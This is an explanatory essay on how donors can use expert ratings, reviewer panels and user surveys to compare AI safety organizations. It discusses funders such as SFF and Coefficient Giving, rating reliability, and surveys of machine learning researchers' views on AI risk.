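# Expert ratings and usefulness surveys as evidence about AI safety organizations

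## What expert ratings are and why donors use them

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Many AI safety organizations depend on donations, and donors often use expert ratings to choose among them. An expert rating is a score, rank or written verdict, given by someone with relevant knowledge, on how good or useful an organization, line of research or piece of work is.

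A donor with $100,000 might be choosing between two organizations. One studies how neural networks work internally, and hopes this will one day help engineers spot a dangerous model before anyone deploys it. The other drafts AI legislation. She wants to fund whichever reduces the risk of catastrophe more per dollar, but nobody can tell her which one that is. A malaria charity can count the nets it hands out, and researchers have run trials to measure how many deaths a net prevents. Nobody can run such a trial for an AI catastrophe. It may be years away, and if it never happens, no one will know which organization, if either, helped prevent it. She can see papers, staff numbers and meetings with legislators, but she needs knowledge of the field to tell which of these matter.

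A donor may not get far by reading on her own. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens to survey the AI safety landscape, and he spent three months on a report that covers 34 areas and identifies 77 organizations. He still set technical research aside, mainly because he thought it was much less neglected than policy advocacy, but also because people with more expertise were already looking for overlooked ideas there. A donor who has only a weekend has even more reason to rely on someone else's judgment.

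More donors may soon be in her position. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees also hold shares, though they cannot sell or donate most of them until spring 2027. It is unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety.

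### Four ways to collect ratings

The simplest method is advisor review, in which a funder consults a few researchers whose judgment it trusts, usually the same ones each time. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, chose the research areas for its 2025 call for technical proposals "in consultation with our technical advisors". It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Some of the consulting is less formal. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a placement listing from a training program for AI safety researchers, includes interviews with outside experts among the tasks of a trainee on the funder's technical team.

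A nomination is a simplified form of advisor review in which the expert only gives a yes. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, which also makes grants, explains on its page *Grantmaking* that it has little capacity for evaluation and so considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Researchers the experts do not know therefore receive no score.

A reviewer panel is more formal, with several people judging the same set of applications under common rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grants mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, runs the best-documented one in the field. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators, or "recommenders", took part in 2025, with six in a Main Track and three each in tracks devoted to fairness and freedom. For each application, a recommender drew a curve estimating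 how much good another dollar would do, given the dollars already committed. The recommenders adjusted their curves after discussion. Meanwhile, Tallinn drew his own curves to show how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software used all these curves to calculate proposed grants, and Tallinn made some final changes. The final recommendations totaled $34.33 million.

A survey of researchers reaches more people than an expert panel but in less depth. A questionnaire sent to a large part of the field might have researchers rate how promising each of a dozen lines of research looks. Respondents spend minutes where a panelist may spend hours, and many will know some of the items only by reputation. However, the survey gives donors the views of people no funder would have thought to consult.

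A survey of users goes to the people an organization is supposed to help, such as legislative aides who received its briefings, engineers who ran its tests, or former students of its course. Users know whether the work changed what they did, while other raters have to guess. But users can't easily judge whether the change made anyone safer, and the survey never reaches people who looked at the work and found no use for it.

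### What exactly the expert is rating

An expert can rate a paper, an agenda, an organization, or a marginal grant. An agenda is a research program with its own problem and method, which several organizations may pursue. Rating a marginal grant means judging how much good the next sum of money would do. Donors often use a rating of one of these to judge another, but a high rating for one does not reliably imply a high rating for another.

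A paper can be correct and original but not useful. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant in 2016 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then known for mathematical work on AI safety, it arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best. It ended up with strong reservations about the research but recommended $500,000 on other grounds. A year later it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes two separate doubts from the year before, one about the technical quality of MIRI's output and one about whether its whole approach was worth more than rival ones. Among the reasons for the increase, it lists a very positive review of one result, on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved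 them. That review addresses the doubt about quality much more than the doubt about the approach.

That review also depended on another rating, this one of the reviewer. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's description of the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety whom at least one of the funder's close advisors rated as outstanding.

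A funder may love a research agenda but distrust the people pursuing it or the way they are managed. Even a single organization can be too coarse a unit to judge, since a funder may support its teams to different degrees. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $28,000 for Rethink Priorities' AI strategy team and $166,000 for its worldview investigation team.

Our donor needs a rating of the marginal grant, and this is where an organization's good overall reputation can mislead her most. Suppose organization A does 10 units of good with each of its first 300,000 dollars and 1 unit with each dollar after that, while B does 5 units per dollar up to $400,000. Fully funded, A produces 3 million units and B 2 million, so any sensible expert would rank A above B. But if A has already raised its $300,000 and B is still short of $400,000, the donor's next dollar does five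 times as much good at B. Real organizations can be in a similar position to A. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research in 2026. Praise for Redwood may be entirely deserved and still give a small donor little information about what her $100,000 would add.

Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draw curves showing how much they value the next dollar to each organization. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* gives recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding, which the organizers produced by rerunning the simulation with a bigger budget, $5 million bigger in one scenario. Few other ratings are as easy for an outside donor to use.

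### Agreement and accuracy

The usefulness of expert ratings depends on their inter-rater reliability and their validity. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters' scores for the same items agree. Validity is how well the scores track what they are meant to measure, which here is an organization's real contribution to reducing risk. The two are easy to confuse. In the invented example below, three raters score four organizations from 1 to 10, and the true values are known.

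| Organization | True contribution | Scores if the raters agree and are right | Scores if the raters agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8, 9, 8 | 2, 2, 1 |
| B | 6 | 6, 6, 7 | 4, 3, 4 |
| C | 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 6, 6, 7 |
| D | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 8, 9, 8 |

The last two columns contain the same twelve numbers, assigned to different organizations, so any measure of agreement is identical for both. Raters can all agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a mistaken theory of where the danger lies or are all impressed by the same famous name. A real donor doesn't have the "true contribution" column, so she can't tell from the scores which of the two situations she is in. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the average steadier but no more accurate.

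The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. In words, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters looking at the same item:

intraclass correlation = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance among raters of the same item)

For either set of scores in the table, the variance between organizations is about 8.48 and the variance among raters of the same organization is about 0.33, which gives 8.48 ÷ 8.81, or 0.96. A value near 1 means that one rater's score could nearly replace all three. A value of 0 means that two scores of the same organization are no more alike than two scores of different organizations. "Real" differences here include any that the raters see in common, even if they result from a shared mistake.

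The figure also depends on which items the raters see. If a funder had already screened the candidates, reducing the variance between them to 0.33, the same raters with the same small disagreements would produce a figure of only 0.5. Low agreement on a shortlist can just mean that the candidates on it are similar.

Low reliability limits validity. If raters' errors are random, a typical rater's scores cannot correlate with the truth by more than the square root of the intraclass correlation, so an intraclass correlation of 0.25 caps that correlation at 0.5. An unusually good judge might do better, and part of the dispute over whom donors should listen to is about whether anyone can identify such a judge.

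Actual panels are messier than the table. In SFF's 2025 round, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 for SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, while the Freedom Track recommended $77,000. For PIBBSS, a research group that brings ideas from biology and social science to AI safety, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. These sums also reflect how far Tallinn chose to defer to each recommender, so they are imperfect as scores, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the two tracks viewed the field differently.

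### A small field with a few large funders

AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Most of the roughly 70 technical organizations had ten staff or fewer. This rough count omits academics who do safety research without using the label, and some Chinese groups. Even at twice the size, the field would employ fewer people than one large hospital. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending grants in the field in early 2026.

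The money is concentrated too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for charitable funding, gives these estimates for the largest funders as of November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
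| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |

Five smaller funders expect to give $53 million between them. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another, but Coefficient Giving clearly supplies more than half of the total. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The private opinions of very few people can therefore decide much of what the field does.

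The field is small, so raters tend to know the people they rate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's backers. FAR.AI also makes grants, from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it for that purpose. Manifund notes that in 2026 FAR.AI joined a panel of nine outside organizations that SFF's organizers consult on contested grants. Three of the four publicly named panel members had received SFF recommendations the year before.

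Individuals overlap in much the same way. Two of the Main Track's recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. MIRI's recommended funding in that round was $1,607,000, nearly all of it from the Freedom Track, on which neither of them sat. Soares and another 2025 recommender, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, later evaluated applications for Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar process. These overlaps are not necessarily improper, but a donor who wanted an informed opinion of FAR.AI or MIRI from somebody with no tie to them or their backers would have few people to ask.

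People disagree about whose ratings a donor should use and how much weight to give them. Some favor insiders, people who work in the AI safety community or move in its social circle, because they think nobody else knows the work well enough to judge it. Others prefer mainstream reviewers, machine learning or computer science researchers from outside that community, because they have fewer friends to please and no prior commitment to its assumptions. Others would follow whoever has the best record of recognizing good work before it was obvious, rather than average many ratings. And some would give all ratings little weight because no one has yet shown that they track what an organization contributes.

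## The case for asking people who know the work

One argument for asking insiders is that outsiders can see little of an organization's work. A research paper lists its authors, but a reader can't tell from it who had the idea, who got the experiments to work, or how many approaches the team tried and dropped. A policy group may be unable to publish its advice to a legislator, or to claim credit when the legislator takes it. Colleagues and collaborators know much of this, and they can also tell whether a technical result was hard to get. On this view, a donor deciding whether to fund a team for another year does better to ask these insiders than to ask an impartial stranger, who would have to guess.

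Funders make much the same argument about their own staff. A Coefficient Giving hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), credits the staff with a decade of watching what their grants did or didn't achieve, and with access to private information about grantees. In the comments, someone who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF asked why grantmaking needed so many specialists, when SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after looking into organizations for a month or two. The post's author replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the same organizations, but that in some cases the author knew specific reasons to be pessimistic.

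The reply also gave three reasons why an organization that Coefficient Giving likes may still be short of money. It may want other funders, be waiting for review, or be able to use more money well but not well enough to clear the funder's bar. The reason should affect an outside donor's decision, but she can't tell what it is from the funding gap alone. She also has to trust the insider's verdict, because she can't check the knowledge behind it. One former Coefficient Giving grantmaker says he can't describe many of the most impressive successes he knows of because they are too sensitive.

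### How funders use expert advice

In an early example from 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a grant competition for AI safety research with $6 million from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how Open Philanthropy decided whether to add money. A program officer went through the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and now the chief executive of Anthropic.

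Open Philanthropy read the applications, which let it check what FLI was telling it. FLI had polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy concluded that significantly fewer were very strong than the estimate implied, but it still thought good projects would miss out on funding, and contributed $1,186,000. Its staff also talked to applicants, some of whom were considering withdrawing because the sums on offer hardly justified the work of applying. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did disappear between rounds, and nobody could have learned either of these things by scoring the proposals that remained.

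The funder was more cautious about how well experts could judge the value of the research. It thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter, and it said the grant's main risk was that the work might contribute nothing useful to AI safety. Amodei could help pick out strong proposals, but that didn't remove the risk.

Coefficient Giving now has more of this expertise on its own staff, though still not much. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), by a member of its technical team, reported that three grant investigators were handling over $140 million that year, up from $40 million the year before. Mendel conceded that the team neglected some areas because it lacked the time, or "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". Even people who work in the field can be unfamiliar with much of its research. A colleague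 commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because the colleague knew those areas less well. Both were recruiting, so they had reason to stress how much one knowledgeable person can add. But another commenter argued that most of the funder's grantmakers didn't understand the hard parts of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

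The Long-Term Future Fund tried to avoid this problem by using part-time grantmakers. Its closing notice, *Closing the LTFF* (2026), says the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research and policy work. The notice also expresses doubt that full-time grantmaking leaves people much room to develop deep views. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. Many went to individuals or new projects, where there is little published work to judge and it helps to know the person.

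Its successor has a full-time team instead. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that a fund gains expertise by seeing thousands of applications and tracking what becomes of them. The first fund claimed to know the work from doing it, while its successor claims to know it from comparing many attempts. I expect a practitioner to be better at spotting a technical mistake and a full-time grantmaker to be better at recognizing a plan that has failed before.

 

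Government funders also consult experts, and separate their roles more firmly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Under the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor". The sponsor, the expert who knew the proposal best, then had no part in the final panel's assessment. The first stage was much quicker, with at most 500 words for applicants to set out their problem and one week between the deadline and the results. This stage eliminated about seven in eight applicants before the in-depth expert review began.

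The UK AI Security Institute spread the reviewing among more people for an earlier program on making society resilient to AI. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. An expert panel then assessed those 82, and the institute chose 20.

### A poll on whether a project would do harm

A funder may also want to know whether people in the field oppose its plans. In 2023 a program officer at Open Philanthropy was planning two calls for proposals on measuring what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could do in the real world. The officer thought better measurements would help people prepare for powerful AI but might also speed up its development, for example by revealing commercial uses. There was a risk of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which many people could each launch a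 project alone and the most optimistic may do so even when most of the others think it harmful.

The officer therefore wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, choosing them to cover academia, AI companies, policy and various schools of thought. They received a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page project description. The main question was whether the calls would be positive or negative, all things considered but "ignoring opportunity cost". Of the 30 who replied, 25 answered "positive" or "lean positive", four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven had felt torn at first. Most rated their views as largely independent of other people's.

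The poll is good evidence that the plan didn't face broad opposition. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been against it, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favor. One critic objected that an independent party should have run the poll, since it wasn't anonymous and the officer had a lot of influence over funding in the field. Some respondents may have softened their answers as a result.

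The officer's question left out opportunity cost, so a favorable answer meant only that the respondent thought the project was better than nothing. A donor needs to know whether it is better than the alternatives. One of the project's strongest supporters thought there was about a 50% chance that the officer had something better to do.

### Asking the users

The people who use the work also have inside knowledge. The researcher Michael Aird, who surveyed readers of his own writing, has argued that such surveys should be more common among research organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

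Aird says it is hard to get clear feedback on research, particularly on whether it improves the world. He thinks some of the best available signs are whether people pay attention to the research, find it well reasoned, and change their beliefs or plans because of it. Without a survey, a researcher hears mainly from people who choose to get in touch under their own names, and they are likely to be admirers. A survey prompts other readers to respond and lets them do so anonymously. Aird expects some bias to remain, but perhaps less of it. He spent only a little over an hour preparing and promoting his survey and about two hours analyzing it, and felt that he had benefited noticeably, though not enormously. He thought surveys might be less useful to organizations such as MIRI, which write mostly for other researchers and can see who builds on their papers.

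Rethink Priorities ran a survey of this kind in 2019, when it worked mostly on animal welfare and had also published a series on nuclear weapons. It invited 110 funders and other decision-makers, and 47 answered. They marked which pieces of work they had heard of, rated those as "not at all useful", "not so useful", "somewhat useful" or "very useful", and said whether the work had changed their beliefs or actions. The list included a decoy, climate change, on which Rethink Priorities had published nothing. Five people said they had heard of its climate change work, but none of them said it had changed their beliefs.

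Of the 47 people who replied, 27 (57%) said that Rethink Priorities had changed their beliefs. Another 63 were invited but didn't reply, so the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 25%, if none of those 63 had changed their minds, to 82%, if all of them had. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because people who found the work useful had more reason to reply.

Respondents reported more modest effects on their actions: 7 influenced donations, 13 changes to research, 22 other changes (mostly unspecified), and no influenced hiring decisions. Of the 14 people who rated the nuclear weapons series, half called it very useful and none called it useless, yet 10 readers said it hadn't changed what they did. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute let Rethink Priorities publish their answers. The one who found the series "very useful" reported no change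 in his actions, while the one who found it only "somewhat useful" reported a change in research. A donor who saw only the usefulness ratings would have ranked these two cases in the wrong order.

A survey closer to AI safety came in 2022 from the host of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers. He asked people to rate learning resources on which they had spent more than 30 minutes, from 0 ("not at all" useful) to 4 ("extremely"). To keep people from flattering him, he had others promote the survey and tried to hide that it was his. He got 99 usable sets of ratings. Multiplying a resource's average rating by the number of people who rated it gives its total usefulness:

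| Resource | Average usefulness | Total usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2.6 | 167 |
| *Superintelligence* (book) | 2.6 | 166 |
| Rob Miles's videos | 2.7 | 131 |
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 107 |
| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 85 or less |
| AXRP | 2.6 | 59 |

AI Safety Camp, a program where participants work on research projects together, had the highest average, but at most 25 people rated it. They had also chosen to spend far more time on it than a podcast takes, so they were probably more enthusiastic to begin with. Ratings also depended on the intended audience, which a single usefulness score would not show. Asked on a similar scale how likely they were to recommend a resource, paid alignment researchers gave AXRP 3.3 for their peers and 1.9 for newcomers.

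### How the question changes the answer

Open Philanthropy ran the most elaborate of these surveys in 2020 to learn what had helped people into work that it considered important for the long-term future, including AI safety. With help from advisors, it chose 242 people whose careers looked especially valuable and offered each $200 to complete a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. Of these, 217 (about 90%) completed it, so non-response can't have distorted the results much.

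Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot to have positive impact". Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for a slight help, 3 for a help and 10 for a large help, with matching negative points for hindrances. In one version, it also weighted each person's points by its rough guess at how much good that person's career would do.

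Some results were similar however the funder counted. Rose, who wrote up the survey, reports that the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer did well on several measures. Other results depended heavily on the wording of the question. Open Philanthropy, the funder, came first or second when respondents worked from its list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Respondents knew who was asking, and some may have been giving it credit for other groups it funded. A list can remind people of help they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to answer whether they like an organization instead of whether it helped them.

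The choice of points also affects the ranking. If "helped a lot" is worth 10 points and "helped" is worth 3, a group that ten people say helped them a lot beats a group that thirty people say helped them, by 100 points to 90. If "helped a lot" is worth only 5 points, the first group loses by 50 to 90. OpenAI scored much better with the career weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

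As Rose acknowledges, the survey data come mainly from success stories. People whom an organization had put off entirely, or who had drifted away, were unlikely to be invited, and a high response rate can't correct for that.

In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026), an AI safety organization that researches trends in AI, printed ten survey replies from people who use its work. Several describe specific uses. For example, a manager at Coefficient Giving used its figures in estimating when advanced AI might arrive, and a Google DeepMind scientist said his company applied a method that Epoch had helped develop to its internal models. Such replies are more informative than a score because a donor could ask the respondents for details. But Epoch AI selected them for a report that also appeals for donations, and it doesn't give the number of people it asked, the response rate or any critical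 answers. The replies therefore show that some serious people use the work, but not how typical those people are.

### From useful to safer

Even complete and candid answers wouldn't show whether the work reduced risk. A better measure of AI capabilities might help a regulator decide when to intervene and help a company decide what to build next, and both could truthfully call it very useful. Open Philanthropy's program officer had this problem in mind before the 2023 poll, and asking satisfied users wouldn't have solved it. The donor would still have to rely on expert opinion about which uses make a catastrophe less likely.

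Users also find it hard to say what would have happened without the work. Suppose a legislative aide reports that a briefing led her to add a safety rule to a bill, but there was an 80% chance she would have added it anyway because another group was pressing for it. A count of changed actions would give the briefing full credit, when it deserves only a fifth of that. Open Philanthropy asked in its 2020 questionnaire whether something else would have had a similar effect, but it did not use the answers in any of its main measures of impact.

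People may not be good at such estimates even when someone asks. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people about how much AI tools improved their productivity, it found it hard to determine how much surveys overstate the gains compared with experiments. It still recommends surveys as a cheap source of evidence with different weaknesses. Researchers can test a productivity tool by giving it to some workers and not others, but most AI safety organizations have no comparable experiment for checking what their users say.

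## The case for reviewers from mainstream machine learning

Everyone in Open Philanthropy's 2023 poll had spent years working full-time on existential risk from AI. They can tell a donor which safety projects their colleagues respect, but they all decided long ago that the field was worth joining. Researchers who found the arguments for joining weak presumably chose other work, so a donor who polls only insiders never hears from them. Polling more insiders is unlikely to reveal a mistake in the field's basic assumptions.

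A mainstream reviewer might be a professor who works on computer vision. She doesn't need a grant from Coefficient Giving, her friends don't run safety nonprofits, and calling a safety paper worthless would hardly affect her career. She has also reviewed many papers, so she can tell when a sample is too small, when a new method only looks good because the authors compared it with a weak one, and when somebody published the same idea fifteen years ago under another name.

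Safety research often doesn't get this kind of checking because much of it appears first on online forums or an organization's own website. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the organizers of a planned journal for the field, calls feedback there "extremely uneven" and says that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

A sound experiment on language models ought to impress even some experts who doubt that it will ever prevent a catastrophe. It may fail to do so for innocent reasons, such as an obscure topic or skeptics who are too busy to read it. But if an organization has published for years and can't point to one respected outsider who thinks its work is good, a donor should worry and ask why.

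Insiders reply that these reviewers can judge whether a study is well done, but often don't accept that the problem it addresses is real, or have never studied that problem. A reviewer who thinks losing control of AI is science fiction will see little use in even a clever way to prevent it.

### Good research and useful research

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether the research is good and the other about whether it matters for risk. Suppose a team says it can detect when a small language model is withholding information. A mainstream reviewer can check whether the method beats simpler ones and whether it works on models the team didn't use to develop it. Her experience with this kind of experiment qualifies her to do this, and she may have more of it than an insider who works on policy or theory.

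Whether the method matters for risk also depends on at least three other questions. Will future systems hide dangerous plans? Would the method still work on systems far more capable than the ones tested? Would AI companies use it? Insiders have usually thought longer about the first question, so they know the arguments better, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes. Technical skill helps mostly with the second. Someone who works at an AI company may be the best judge of the third.

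A single overall score combines a reviewer's opinion of the research with their opinion of the danger it addresses. If a skeptical professor gives the paper 3 out of 10, the donor can't tell whether the experiments were sloppy or the professor thinks the danger is imaginary. Sloppy experiments would be a reason not to fund that team, but doubts about the danger would apply equally to every safety team. Open Philanthropy, which consulted both kinds of reviewer in its 2016 review of MIRI, had to weigh the two questions separately. A donor could also ask the professor to suppose that the danger is real and say whether the method would help.

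### What mainstream researchers think of safety research

Three surveys give some idea of how many mainstream researchers accept the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of about 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 took part, or 15% of those reached. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about 10% of those invited. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and nearly a tenth were safety researchers.

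| Question | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How much should society prioritize AI safety research, compared with now? | 70% said more | Grace and colleagues |
| Does a well-known argument about AI control point at an important problem? | 54% called it very important or among the field's most important | Grace and colleagues |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | 10.6% malicious use, 8.8% misinformation, 4.0% alignment and control, 3.4% existential risk | O'Donovan and colleagues |
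| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed | Field |
| Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed | Field |

The 70% is up from 49% in 2016, but it is weaker support for the field than it looks. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, and half the respondents saw an example about bias. The example made no difference to the results, but a researcher who wants more work on biased hiring software and none on runaway AI could still have answered "more". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a similar figure, 68%, using another broad definition that included making systems more robust and trustworthy. Neither result shows whether respondents would fund any particular safety organization.

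The argument about control comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a highly capable AI system might carry out a request literally even when the result isn't what people meant. Most respondents thought this problem was harder than others in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. The answer about value is more useful to a donor than the 70% figure, because an important problem can still be a poor use of the next researcher's time if it is too hard or it is too early to make progress. A reviewer who holds this view might give a safety proposal a low score without dismissing the danger.

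The 3.4% figure has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out people who take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else. It also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK's summary of the same survey, says the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, which is still a small minority. But when Grace and colleagues asked directly about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, the median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

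It's unclear how seriously to take those probabilities. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that most machine learning researchers will write a number on a survey that doesn't correspond to anything they believe. If so, a professor could answer "5%" and still review safety proposals as though the chance were zero.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey.

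AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So worried researchers probably didn't produce that figure by being more likely to respond, though a few people like Dietterich did stay away.

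AI Impacts also criticizes the rival survey for a response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analyzed came from about 4% of the people they invited. They acknowledge that the people who chose to answer may not be typical.

All these answers date from early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Opinions about its pace can shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents expected roughly human-level AI became 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question. Over that period, the share who wanted more safety research rose by only two percentage points, so faster progress may not have changed their view of it much.

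### Does unfamiliarity explain the skepticism?

If outsiders are skeptical because they haven't studied the problem, those who know more about it should be less skeptical. Field found some evidence of this. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name of "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

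However, people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it, so skepticism may cause the unfamiliarity. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None changed people's views much. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is far less than studying a subject. The insiders' explanation could still be right, but a donor shouldn't assume that a reading list would persuade a skeptical reviewer.

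The survey also covered standard machine learning concepts, and the safety researchers knew the harder ones slightly less well than the other respondents. This is weak evidence for the complaint that insiders lack technical depth, because the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded it.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, studied reactions to the arguments themselves. They had about 28 machine learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three major conferences, rate eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

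The researchers' favorite was the start of a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. The three pieces they liked least were by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, all well known for their work on AI risk. Gates and Burns thought these three were great, and said effective altruists they knew liked them too. The researchers commonly asked for more evidence and less philosophy, and wanted to hear from people who worked in AI.

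The insiders' favorite arguments may be weaker than insiders think. But the researchers could see who had written each piece, and some may have been judging the author instead of the argument. In the comments on Gates and Burns's post, one reader suggested repeating the test with the authors' names swapped. Another pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so there is less in them to object to. An organization could likewise win over mainstream reviewers by doing solid work that doesn't address the problem its donors care about.

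The test was small, and everyone went through the material in the same order, so it can't show which of the top two entries people liked more. The first scored 5.7 out of 7 and the second, a talk by Gates, scored 5.4. The gap between the top and bottom of the list deserves more attention than the exact order.

### Are specialists kinder to work like their own?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers were harsher on research that resembled their own, whereas a donor might worry that they would go easy on it. The study used a real grant competition at an American medical school for ideas about diseases of the hormone system. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, only some of whom specialized in these diseases. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, from 1 to 10 for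 likely impact, working alone and without knowing who had written them.

A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured the distance between a proposal and an evaluator by comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. In the team's preferred estimate, the most distant proposals scored 0.86 points higher than the closest ones. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to specialists getting worse proposals.

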